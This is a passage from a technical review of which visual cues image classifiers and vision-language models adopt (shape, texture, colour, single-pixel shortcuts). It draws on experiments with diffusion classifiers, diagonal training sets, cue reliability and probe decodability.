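Later in 2023, three image generators surpassed ViT-22B. An image generator turns a description into a picture and has no list of classes to choose from. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) used the generators as classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* by testing which description best explains a given picture. If all classes are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable class is the one that makes the picture most probable.

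A diffusion model cannot calculate that probability directly, but its reconstruction error gives an estimate. The procedure adds noise to the picture of the cat with elephant skin, then has the model remove the noise with the prompt "A bad photo of a cat". It does the same for "elephant" and each of the other categories, and repeats this with many amounts of noise. The total error for class y is

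error(y) = average of w_t × ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

x is the original picture, x_t the picture with an amount t of noise between 0 and 1, and x̃ the reconstruction. The class with the lowest error is the answer. The weight w_t = exp(−7t) makes light noise count most: it is about 0.50 at t = 0.1 and only 0.03 at t = 0.5.

Two of the generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models and scored 99% and 93%. The third, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece, can calculate the probability directly, and scored 92%. Individual people scored between 92% and 99%.

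Jaini and colleagues noticed that the diffusion models' reconstructions usually lacked the conflicting texture, perhaps because noise hides fine detail more than broad form. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the same kind of noise. Its score rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they added noise to the test images too. So a CNN can close most of the gap with a generator's score without generating images. The last 21 points may have little to do with the network, since noise in the test images directly weakens their texture. Accuracy on the unusual images fell from 56% to 43%.

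Low resolution may have helped Imagen, which received pictures only 64 pixels wide, though Stable Diffusion worked at 512. The prompts also matter. With the same weights, CLIP scored 57% using its usual set of 80 prompts and 80% using a single prompt, which is what the generators had. Switching to one prompt also lowered CLIP's accuracy on the unusual images from 71% to 55%.

### Models that answer in words

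A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder, often CLIP, to a language model that writes the answer. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) measures the shape-bias score from these written answers in two ways. In the first, the model chooses which of the 16 categories, listed as lettered options, best describes the image. In the second, the model writes a short description, and a separate program finds the category name closest to it in meaning.

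Shape-bias scores ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when the models chose from lettered options, and were similar when they wrote descriptions, apart from an outlier at 38.2%. All but the outlier favoured shape, though less than people do. The models, which included GPT-4V and early versions of LLaVA, are now old.

Most of a VLM's preference for shape seems to come from its encoder. Gavrikov and colleagues compared eleven VLMs with the encoders inside them. Five favoured shape more than their encoders did and six favoured it less, with differences from −9.5 to +7.4 points. Four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. These results give little support to their conclusion that combining vision with language makes a model favour shape more than its encoder would.

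The language model affects how decisively the VLM answers. In three models whose probabilities were available, nearly all the probability went to one option. The second most likely option was usually unrelated to the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two options included both shape and texture for only 17.7% of images.

Prompts can shift the preference somewhat. Asking for the texture lowered the score more than asking for the shape raised it, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape. The researchers also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, telling it how each had scored. The best prompts moved the score of one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. They chose these prompts using the test images, so a user should not expect the same range in practice. Instructions have a similarly limited effect on people, whose score was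 still about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

### Seven other conflicts

In November 2026, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues extended this work in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*. They tested 15 newer VLMs from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, with up to 38 billion weights, and collected ten human answers per image. The results show which kinds of cue a prompt can select, but they do not update the earlier scores because none of the seven conflicts sets shape against texture.

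Each image combines pictures of objects from different classes. Three conflicts are spatial, setting left against right, top against bottom, and foreground against background. A fourth combines the low spatial frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) of one picture with the high ones (fine detail) of another. A fifth splits two pictures into waves and combines the amplitude (strength) of one picture's waves with the phase (position) of the other's. A sixth puts three grey pictures into the red, green and blue channels of one image, and the last prints the name of one object over a picture of another.

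The table shows the share of answers matching any cue in the image that followed the named cue. The model columns give the range over four VLMs with neutral prompts and with prompts optimised to select that cue.

| Cue | People | VLMs, neutral prompt | VLMs, targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51.2% | 47.2–72.2% | 99.8–100% |
| Printed word | 32.5% | 6.6–43.3% | 98.5–99.6% |
| Background | 40.5% | 44.7–48.1% | 53.5–68.1% |
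| Low frequencies | 79.5% | 42.1–60.4% | 56.5–67.5% |
| Green channel | 71.2% | 47.1–60.9% | 48.8–64.0% |
| Amplitude | 2.6% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.2–3.5% |

The conflict between low and high frequencies most resembles the one between shape and texture, because high frequencies carry fine detail, which includes most texture. None of the 15 models followed low frequencies more than 61.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for people. But people's preference depends on viewing conditions, because fine detail disappears when an image is small or far away.

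Only the preference for the object over the printed word changed consistently with model size. The smallest Qwen3.5 model followed the object in 29.4% of its answers and the largest in 96.5%, and InternVL3.5 showed a similar rise. Models can still follow the word when the competing cue is weaker. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested several older VLMs on colour words printed in the wrong colour, and they overwhelmingly followed the word over the ink colour.

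Prompts may fail for some cues because the information is harder to read from the model's layers. At the best layer, linear probes identified the objects in the left-right, top-bottom and word conflicts with 96% to 99% accuracy. They reached at most 86% for foreground and background, 72% for frequencies, 62% for amplitude and phase, and 49% for the colour channels. Showing a VLM five solved examples instead of describing the cue hardly ever worked.

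The researchers then trained 32 "steering tokens", lists of numbers that enter the image encoder alongside the patches, and left the VLM's own weights unchanged. In the two VLMs they tried, the tokens raised answers following the background to about 97% and answers following low frequencies to about 99%. They mostly failed to raise answers following the colour channels, and failed completely for amplitude. So for several cues, neither the architecture nor the trained weights fix the network's preference.

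### How much is left for architecture?

Networks with the same architecture can perform very differently depending on how they were trained. On Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams, a ViT trained on labelled images got both images right in 23.6% of the pairs. A ViT of the same design trained with SigLIP, a method similar to CLIP, did so in 77.8%, though the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Captions are not essential for a high score, since DINOv2, a ViT trained without labels or text, reached 61.1%.

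Doshi and colleagues also tested whether long-range attention was responsible. DINOv2's anagram score dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could attend only to patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could attend only to more distant patches. Restricting attention to nearby patches disrupted the label-trained ViT less. Both networks could combine distant parts of a picture, but DINOv2 relied on this much more.

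Data also seems to matter more than architecture for which conflict images a network gets wrong. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports an error consistency of 0.48 between ResNet-50 and a small ViT, but only 0.27 between the same ResNet-50 and one trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet is an extreme change of data, so an ordinary change might have had a smaller effect.

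A July 2026 study, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, suggests that recent ViTs encode shape after many kinds of training. Linear probes trained to separate objects from their backgrounds still worked for most of the ViTs after the textures were replaced at random, whether the ViTs had been trained with labels, captions or neither. This result does not show which cue the networks would follow if the cues conflicted.

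Transformers do appear to have higher shape-bias scores than ResNet-50 when trained with the same data and augmentation, but this may reflect ResNet-50's old design more than convolution itself. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ViTs with ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows design choices from transformers. With ordinary labels, the ViT had the higher score. CLIP training raised the scores of the two architectures by 7% and 12%, leaving a marginal gap. Architecture therefore seems to explain a modest part of the rise in scores since ResNet-50. The rest cannot yet be divided between scale and language training, because CLIP added hundreds of millions of images along with the captions.

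## Which cue does a network adopt when several predict the label equally well?

A network trained on photographs may follow a cue because it was the most reliable or because it was the easiest to learn. Training sets in which several cues predict the label equally well rule out the first explanation.

### The diagonal training set

Scimeca and colleagues call such a training set diagonal, because its red triangles, blue squares and green ellipses fill only the diagonal of a table of colours and shapes. The other combinations appear only in the test. The full experiment uses four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation) with three values each, so the training set contains three of the 3^4 = 81 possible combinations. Other properties, such as the object's position, vary at random.

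To score a network, the researchers relabel the same test images once for each cue. Suppose there are K cues, each with values numbered from 1 to L, and i_k is the value of cue k in a given image. The network's accuracy for cue k is

acc_k = (1/L^K) × Σ Pr(answer = i_k)

The sum runs over all L^K combinations, including the few from training.

A network that follows colour perfectly has 100% accuracy for colour, but it is right about shape only when the colour and the shape have the same number. Each colour shares its number with one of the L shapes, so the network's accuracy for shape is 1/L. In the three-by-three table, the colour rule gives the shape's label only in the three diagonal cells, so its accuracy for shape is 3/9, or 33.3%. The same holds for every other cue, so no network can score 100% on two cues.

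A shape accuracy of 33.3% is therefore not evidence that the network uses shape. A network that followed colour in three of the six disputed cells and shape in the other three would score 66.7% on both shape and colour, while one that guessed at random would score 33.3% on both. The shape-bias score would be 50% for both networks, so it is less informative than the two accuracies.

### What the networks followed

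The researchers trained three kinds of network ten times each, starting from different random weights: a 20-layer ResNet, a small ViT, and a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. All three followed colour, with accuracies near 100%. The ViT and the fully connected network scored about 33.3% on every other cue. The ResNet's answers also reflected scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order.

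When the researchers removed colour as a cue and trained again, the networks adopted scale instead, and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same. So the networks could learn from scale, but hardly did so while colour was available.

Convolution cannot explain this order, because two of the three networks don't use it in the way a CNN does. But the order may depend heavily on how the experimenters drew the objects. A single pixel of a solid red object reveals its colour, while telling a triangle from a square requires comparing many pixels, at any position and angle. Colour might not have come first if the objects had been three similar shades of blue instead of red, green and blue.

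The researchers repeated the experiment with UTKFace, a set of about 33,000 face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Each cue had two values, so a network that ignores a cue scores 50% on it. All three architectures scored highest on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and gender scored highest when ethnicity was no longer a cue. No cue came close to 100%, although the networks classified new diagonal faces almost perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Or the networks may have combined the three labelled cues. A network that took a majority vote of age, gender and ethnicity would classify every diagonal face correctly and score 75% on each cue.

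A follow-up suggests that these preferences are hard to shift. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) tried to make networks differ from one another. They trained 100 ResNets on each of three diagonal sets. With ordinary training, every network scored highest on colour for the drawn shapes, on ethnicity for UTKFace, and on pale skin, rather than an oval face, for a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers then rewarded the networks for disagreeing on other images, including off-diagonal ones. At least 84% still followed colour on the drawn shapes, and most of those that switched moved to scale. On UTKFace, up to 38% moved away from ethnicity.

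### Is the preferred cue the simplest one?

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. No general method can calculate this, so they used network size as a stand-in. They trained ResNets of different widths to name one cue at a time, and recorded how many parameters (adjustable weights) a network needed to get its error on the training images below 1%. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. No network they tried learned orientation this well, so its figure is over 273,000.

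The link to behaviour comes from a theory about random networks. If someone sets a network's weights at random, the probability that it computes a particular function f has an approximate upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants, with a above zero. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. Complex functions must therefore be rare among random networks. Scimeca and colleagues argue that training is more likely to arrive at a simple rule because more settings of the weights produce it. However, the formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can be rare too. It also describes random weights, and training does not choose weights at random.

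The researchers therefore tried to measure how much of the space of possible weights each cue's solutions occupy. This space has one dimension per weight, so each setting of a network's weights is a point in it. A cue's basin of attraction is the region of starting points from which training on the diagonal set produces a network that follows that cue.

Diagonal training would not produce a network that follows orientation, so to study the basin for orientation, the researchers trained a ResNet on all the combinations, labelled by orientation. They trained the networks for the other cues, including colour, in the same way to keep the amount of data equal. A network that follows orientation also classifies the diagonal set correctly, so it has little error for further training on that set to correct. The researchers then moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction, trained it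 on the diagonal set for 50 epochs (passes through the training images), and tested it again. The further they could move the weights before the network stopped following its cue, the larger they took the basin to be.

Networks initialised around the colour solution returned to colour even when they started far from it. Networks initialised around another cue's solution ended up following colour more often the further they started from that solution.

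| Cue | Order of preference | Parameters needed | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | over 273,000 | 4 |

The complexity estimates match the order of preference exactly, though with only four cues an exact match would happen by chance one time in 24. Ranking the cues by basin size puts shape above scale, but the networks preferred scale, which also needed fewer parameters. So basin size, at least as measured here, does not fully explain the networks' choice.

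The distances that Scimeca and colleagues measured may be unreliable, because two problems with a related method could also affect them. That method, which Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) discuss in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, moves the weights in random directions and records how far they can go before the error rises. Doubling every weight in one layer and halving every weight in the next doesn't change what the network computes, but it may change the effect of a step of a given length. A random direction may also happen to be one of the few in which a small basin extends a long way.

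They also used a method that does not depend on random steps. They connected the colour solution to the orientation solution by a curve through weight space, chosen so that every network along it classifies the diagonal set correctly. Nearly all the networks on the curve followed colour, and only those close to the orientation end followed orientation. Colour therefore seems to occupy much more of the space than orientation, but this comparison does not establish the order of shape and scale.

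Since the complexity estimates come from training ResNets, they may simply measure how hard each cue is for a ResNet. The explanation then comes close to saying that networks adopt whatever they learn most easily. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this idea into a numerical prediction. They assume that a network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

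total cost = cost of describing the rule + N × average cost per image

N is the number of training images. Each image adds the bits needed to record its correct label for someone who already knows the rule, so an unreliable rule needs more bits per image. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per image, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.2 bits per image. The colour rule needs fewer bits in total until there are 3,000 images, after which the shape rule needs fewer.

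In a diagonal set, every cue predicts the label equally well, so the simplest rule keeps its advantage however many images there are. More data of the same kind should therefore never make a network stop using colour. If colour is simpler but less reliable than another cue, more data should eventually make the network switch to that cue.

Marty and colleagues tested the second case on coloured handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as below or above five. They estimated how hard each rule was to learn by training networks on one cue alone and measuring how quickly they learned it. From these estimates they predicted the number of images at which a network trained on several cues would switch from one to another. Across their experiments, which also included a hard-to-learn watermark, the predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched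 gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

### One pixel against an object

Drawn shapes are a weak test of whether networks prefer simple cues over real objects. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change them. Larger networks and adversarial training did not help. The 2026 work reports that the networks' "top ranks", which it takes as their most important features, do respond to the photograph. This would mean that the networks encoded the photograph but did not use it to choose their answers.

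A network can adopt an even smaller cue, a single pixel, when the object in the photograph also predicts the label. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, horse and deer. They enlarged each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one of its 50,176 pixels. The new pixel's position and colour depended on the class, with slight variation from image to image. Most of the networks had already trained on ImageNet, which should have made it easier for them to learn to recognise the objects.

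In tests with the right pixel in place, VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet were almost perfect. When the researchers swapped the pixels between classes, accuracy fell to chance (10%) or below. When they left the pixel out, VGG-16 was close to chance and the ResNet did somewhat better. An earlier version of the study, *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), used an identical pixel for every image in a class. Swapping the pixels there reduced accuracy to zero, so the networks classified by the pixel every time.

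The pixel was the more reliable cue for these networks, since it allowed nearly 100% accuracy, while the same kind of network reached only about 90% on the unaltered photographs. Malhotra and colleagues made the pixel less reliable by leaving it out of some training images. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, VGG-16 classified about 70% of unaltered test photographs correctly. Even when only 70% had it, accuracy did not fully return to 90%. One possible reason is that the network learned about objects mainly from the images without the pixel, which would have left it with far fewer useful examples.

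Two further experiments tested whether a network that can recognise objects still does so when a pixel also predicts the label. In one, only images from three of the ten classes had the pixel. VGG-16 learned to recognise the other seven classes with nearly 90% accuracy, but relied on the pixel for the three classes that had it. Without the pixel, accuracy on those three fell below chance, perhaps because a missing pixel had become evidence for one of the other seven.

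In the other experiment, VGG-16 first learned the unaltered photographs and reached about 90% accuracy. The researchers then added the pixel to every image and continued training. Afterwards, accuracy was 0% with swapped pixels and close to chance with no pixel, so the network had lost its earlier ability to classify the unaltered photographs. People seem to behave differently. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), people learning new categories kept relying on shape even when another feature predicted the category better.

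Malhotra, Evans and Bowers largely removed the effect by replacing the learned filters in VGG-16's first layer with 64 fixed ones modelled on cells in the visual cortex, which respond to edges and bars of a certain width. With wide enough filters, the pixel no longer mattered, though accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from about 95% to about 70%. The filters blur out the pixel before the network can learn from it, but they don't make the network prefer shape. The researchers acknowledge that a larger non-shape cue would get through.

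The architecture may also affect how much networks rely on such marks. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) put a 4×4-pixel white patch in a different place for each class. On all four datasets they tried, ViTs lost the most accuracy when the patch was missing and CNNs lost the least. This is the reverse of what one might expect from the shape-bias scores. But a network that learns objects poorly will also lose a lot of accuracy without the patch, and small ViTs often learn poorly from small datasets.

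### Making texture less reliable

The pixel experiments tested a nearly perfect cue. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied a cue's reliability in steps. They assigned a faint texture to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and laid one of these textures over each photograph. Here the match probability p is the chance that an image has its own class's texture, so at p = 0.1 the texture gives no information about the class.

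The experiments used two kinds of training. In the frozen version, only a linear classifier was trained, using fixed image features that came mostly from pretrained networks such as ResNet-50, a ViT and CLIP. The other version trained all the weights of a small CNN and an 18-layer ResNet. The table shows how often the answers matched the object or the texture when the two conflicted. The last two columns show the CNN and the 18-layer ResNet after one more epoch of training on images whose texture strongly predicted the class.

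| Match probability | Frozen: object | Frozen: texture | Fully trained: object | Fully trained: texture | After one biased epoch: object | After one biased epoch: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 82.7% |
| 0.25 | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 1.7% | 94.1% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.75 | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 99.4% |
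| 1 | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 1, degraded images | 5.6% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

In both versions, the networks relied on texture more often when it was more reliable. The frozen networks relied on the object until the texture was perfectly reliable, while the fully trained ones already favoured texture at p = 0.5.

The relative strength of the two cues may explain the difference. At p = 0.5, the texture of class A appears on half of the images of class A and about 5.6% of the images of each other class, because the other half of each class's images is spread over nine textures. Seeing that texture therefore makes class A nine times as likely as any one of the others. At p = 0.75 the ratio is 27 to 1, and at p = 1 it is infinite. A classifier that combined the two cues optimally would follow the object only if the object gave stronger evidence than the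 texture. The pretrained networks could already recognise many objects, but the fully trained ones got only 30.5% right even when the texture was useless, so for them the texture was often the better guide.

At p = 1, the texture and the object each determine the label, as in a diagonal set. The frozen classifiers followed the texture more often when it was drawn more strongly, on 60.3% of conflict images at the faintest setting and 90.3% at the strongest. Classifiers can therefore follow a cue more often when it is easier to detect, even if it is no more reliable.

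### Degrading an image is not the same as decorrelating a cue

Park and colleagues found that degrading the training images did not stop networks from relying on fine texture. With p still at 1, the frozen classifiers matched the object in only 5.6% of conflicts, even less often than with clear images. When the researchers removed the texture from the test images, these classifiers recognised 12.9% of the objects, compared with 65.9% for those trained at p = 0.1. The degraded texture still identified the class, and the objects had become harder to see.

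Low overall accuracy does not explain this. A ViT's classifier was about 89% accurate on images that kept the training correlation, whether it was trained at p = 0.5 or on degraded images at p = 1. On images where the cues conflicted, it matched the object 72.5% of the time when trained at p = 0.5 and 3.7% when trained on degraded images at p = 1.

Lu and colleagues raised shape-bias scores by degrading images early in training, but their contrast threshold probably removed more texture than shape. The effect of degradation presumably depends on which cue it preserves.

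### How long does the benefit last?

Training at p = 0.1 gave the best results on conflict images, but the benefit faded quickly once texture again predicted the class. After one epoch of such training, the share of object answers fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and after 48 epochs every network followed the texture on every conflict image. Park and colleagues conclude that breaking the link between texture and label has to continue through later training, because doing it early on is not a "one-time inoculation".

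The loss was less complete in a simpler task. Park and colleagues also drew handwritten digits in different textures and trained a very small CNN at various match probabilities, then for one biased epoch. The network that had started at p = 0.25 still gave the correct digit in 63.3% of conflicts, compared with 12.5% for the one that had started at p = 0.75. Perhaps the digits were so easy that the p = 0.25 network was already making few mistakes, leaving little for the new texture cue to correct. But high accuracy did not prevent the loss in VGG-16, which recognised about 90% of the CIFAR-10 photographs before Malhotra and colleagues added their pixel.

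### What the built images leave out

The diagonal experiment shows that networks prefer solid colours to outlines, but its drawn shapes have no texture, so it cannot show whether networks would choose texture over shape if both were equally reliable. Park and colleagues included texture, but they laid it over the background as well as the object, which may favour texture, as it does in the stylized images.

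The artificial datasets also make the cues independent of one another. An experimenter can turn a red triangle blue without changing its outline, but an animal's fur partly determines its outline. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that ordinary datasets may contain hidden cues like their pixel, though they do not know how common or reliable these are. Marty and colleagues point out that real images usually contain several cues that may not be separable, each only partly predicting the label. In that case, a network may do best by combining them and may not adopt any single cue.

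## Does an untrained network's encoding predict which cue it will adopt?

Scimeca and colleagues estimated how hard each cue is to learn by training separate networks to name it. Another estimate takes less computation because it uses an untrained network. The weights of such a network are random, but its layers already respond differently to different pictures. If colour is easier to read from those responses than shape, the network may adopt colour during training. Hermann and Lampinen tested this idea.

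### Reading a cue from random weights

A linear probe, the classifier that measures decodability, turns the activations h of one layer into a probability for each class:

probabilities = softmax(W × h + b)

W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and softmax converts the results into positive probabilities that add up to 1. The experimenter adjusts only W and b until the probabilities fit the labels. This fitting cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

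Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot add information about a picture, but it can rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can pick it out more easily. Even random layers do this to some extent. In a small CNN for handwritten digits, probes on the untrained layers reduced the error from 8% to 2%. Most of the improvement came from the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

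An untrained network can already separate colours. Suppose a random filter multiplies the red, green and blue values of a pixel by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. After the ReLU, a pure red area gives 0.5, a green one 0 and a blue one 0.1. Other random filters give different numbers, so with dozens of filters each colour produces its own pattern of responses, wherever the object is. The responses to an outline, however, change when the object moves or turns.

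A high probe score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned anything. For example, in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy.

### Decodability before training

Hermann and Lampinen named their coloured, textured shapes Trifeature. To make each 224-pixel-wide image, they drew one shape inside a 128-pixel square, rotated it by up to 45 degrees either way and placed it at random. They then added a colour and a separately rotated texture. A patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart. *SynCo* (2026) pairs Trifeature images to test models that combine two inputs. Hermann and Lampinen also used Navon figures.

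They probed the upper layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 before training. For Trifeature, each probe chose among seven values of a cue, so chance was 14.3%. All three cues were decodable above chance. Colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture, in both networks and in every AlexNet layer they probed. Probes for colour were 100% accurate on ResNet-50 and on AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For the Navon figures, chance was 4.3%. Accuracy was over 60% for both the large and the small letter in that AlexNet layer, and about 25% in ResNet-50.

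Decodability fell in AlexNet's later, fully connected layers. The researchers had narrowed two of these layers to 29 units each for Trifeature, so part of the fall may come from reducing thousands of values to 29.

Next they trained networks to name one cue while the other two were unrelated to the label. They tested each network on images where the other two cues had new values, so a network trained to name colour had to do so on shapes it had never seen. Training made the named cue more decodable, unless its decoding accuracy was already 100%. The other two cues became less decodable, but their decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

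### Training on redundant pairs

The researchers then made two cues redundant, so that shape and colour each determined the label in one training set, and shape and texture each did in another. The third cue was unrelated to the label. They fitted the probes afterwards on images in which the cues were independent, because otherwise a probe for shape could have succeeded by detecting colour.

After training, one cue was always much more decodable than the other. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture. Probes of the untrained networks had given the same order.

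Training sometimes made the losing cue less decodable than it was with random weights, even though that cue predicted the label perfectly. In AlexNet, this happened to shape when it competed with colour, in both the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. It also happened to texture in the last convolutional layer when it competed with shape. In ResNet-50, shape fell below its untrained level when it competed with colour. AlexNet's narrow layers cannot fully explain these drops, since ResNet-50 has no such layers.

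The initial order may survive because training on a cue leaves much of the initial encoding in place. To compare two networks, Hermann and Lampinen measured how much each network's responses differed between the two images in every pair, then correlated the two lists of differences. Networks trained on different cues resembled each other less than they resembled untrained networks. The correlation was 0.624 between two networks trained on shape, 0.619 between two untrained networks, and 0.408 between two networks trained on texture, so networks apparently encode texture in more varied ways.

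### Cues of unequal reliability

In another experiment, one cue determined the label completely, and the researchers varied the probability that a second cue matched it. The second cue's decodability generally stayed at or below its untrained level, even when the cue predicted the label correctly most of the time. The researchers had expected decodability to rise with the match probability, but the amount of suppression hardly changed until that probability was very high. At 0.9, the second cue was slightly more decodable in AlexNet than before training.

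To test whether a network would use an easy cue even when a harder one was more reliable, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on 256 strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. The first 16 digits contained the easy cue, which can be computed with a weighted sum. The hard cue was whether exactly one of two particular digits among the other 16 was 1, which a network can't compute without a hidden layer because no weighted sum is enough. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue did, from 50% to 100%. They then measured the network's use of each cue on strings where the other cue gave no information.

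The network already favoured the easy cue when that cue was right only 80% of the time, even though following the hard cue throughout would have given 90% accuracy. The two cues disagree on 26% of the strings (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and the hard cue is right in 69% of those cases.

The 256 training strings contained enough evidence to find the better rule. The right pair of digits would agree with the label in about 230 strings and a wrong pair in about 128, so a program that checked all 120 possible pairs among the 16 digits would easily find the right one. But the network starts from what its random weights already encode. In runs where the easy cue was right 65% of the time, probes could read that cue with about 75% accuracy before training, and the hard cue only at chance. The network learned the easy cue first and used it less as it learned the hard one. A larger training set might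 have changed the outcome in runs where the easy cue was right 80% of the time, since Marty and colleagues predict that more data eventually favours the more reliable rule.

### From decodability to choice

In their digit experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured both which cues the network encoded and which it used. Probes could decode the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. They could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, so decodability was a poor sign that the network used that cue.

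For the images, the researchers measured only decodability and did not report which label a network gave to conflict images. However, shape was poorly decodable from the layer below the output, which rules out a consistent shape rule. The output layer is itself a linear classifier that takes the layer below as input, so if a network labelled every image by its shape, whatever the colour, a probe on that layer could copy the output layer's weights and decode shape just as well. The high decodability of colour does not by itself show that the network used colour, because colour was perfectly decodable before training and could simply have remained so. But only colour and shape predicted the label, so a network that did not consistently use shape must have relied on colour at least in part.

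The diagonal experiments of Scimeca and colleagues did measure which cue networks adopted, and their networks also favoured colour over shape. There is no such agreement for shape and texture. The fully trained networks of Park and colleagues always followed a perfectly reliable texture over the object's shape.

The prediction has also been tested on few cases. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on two of the three possible pairs of cues. The prediction was correct for both pairs, but random guessing would also get both right a quarter of the time. They got the same result in two architectures, but both are CNNs.

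### The same images without labels

Later work with Trifeature found a different order for shape and texture. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with SimCLR, which uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar representations for altered copies of the same picture and different representations for different pictures. Probes on the trained networks always predicted texture more accurately than shape. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, found the same order, with accuracies of 44% for shape, 92% for texture and 100% for colour, where chance was 10%. With MoCo-v2, a related method, the figures were 85%, 99% and 100%.

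The contrastive experiments are not exact replications. Their cues were independent instead of redundant, and no label rewarded one cue over another. Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their training images, whereas SimCLR normally crops at random, which can make shape less useful.

Robinson and colleagues also showed that the training task can change which cues a network encodes. SimCLR's loss for one picture is

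loss = −log[e^(s⁺/τ) ÷ (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ_i e^(s_i/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the descriptions of the two copies, s_i is the similarity between the picture and another picture i, and τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose two other pictures have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. The first counts 1.5 times as much as the second if τ is 1, and 55 times as much if τ is 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the pictures that the network still confuses. If the network already separates pictures by colour, these will share a colour, and it can separate them only by shape, texture or position.

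Networks trained at high temperatures encoded colour well but shape and texture poorly. At low temperatures, the encoding of shape and texture improved and that of colour got worse. Temperature has no effect on a network before training, so the initial encoding cannot by itself determine which cues training will strengthen.

### Why do ImageNet networks follow texture?

Shape may be more decodable than texture in an untrained CNN, yet CNNs trained on ImageNet follow texture on the stylized images. One possible explanation is that texture predicted the label better than shape did in the training photographs, especially after random cropping. Another is the way experimenters draw the cues.

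In Trifeature, texture appears only on the object. The object sits within a 128-pixel square that covers a third of the picture, and most shapes fill only part of that square. In a stylized image, texture covers everything and brings the colours of the style picture with it. Colour was the most decodable cue in Trifeature, so some answers counted as texture in stylized images may come from colour. If these differences explain the two results, the results do not conflict.

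An experiment by Islam and colleagues suggests that the initial order depends on the pictures. Throughout a ResNet-50's training on ImageNet, they repeated their comparison of stylized photographs that share a shape or a texture. At the start, the activations were very sensitive to texture. The number of dimensions encoding texture then fell, and the number encoding shape rose. So for pictures covered in texture, the untrained network's encoding would have predicted a preference for texture. The method differs from a probe, though, and pairs with the same texture also had similar colours.

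Lampinen and colleagues drew their own set of objects, with simpler textures and no rotation, and trained CNNs to name colour, texture and shape through separate outputs. The networks learned colour first and shape last. Colour has come first in all of these experiments, but the order of shape and texture has varied with the drawings and the training method.

### Shape inside ImageNet networks

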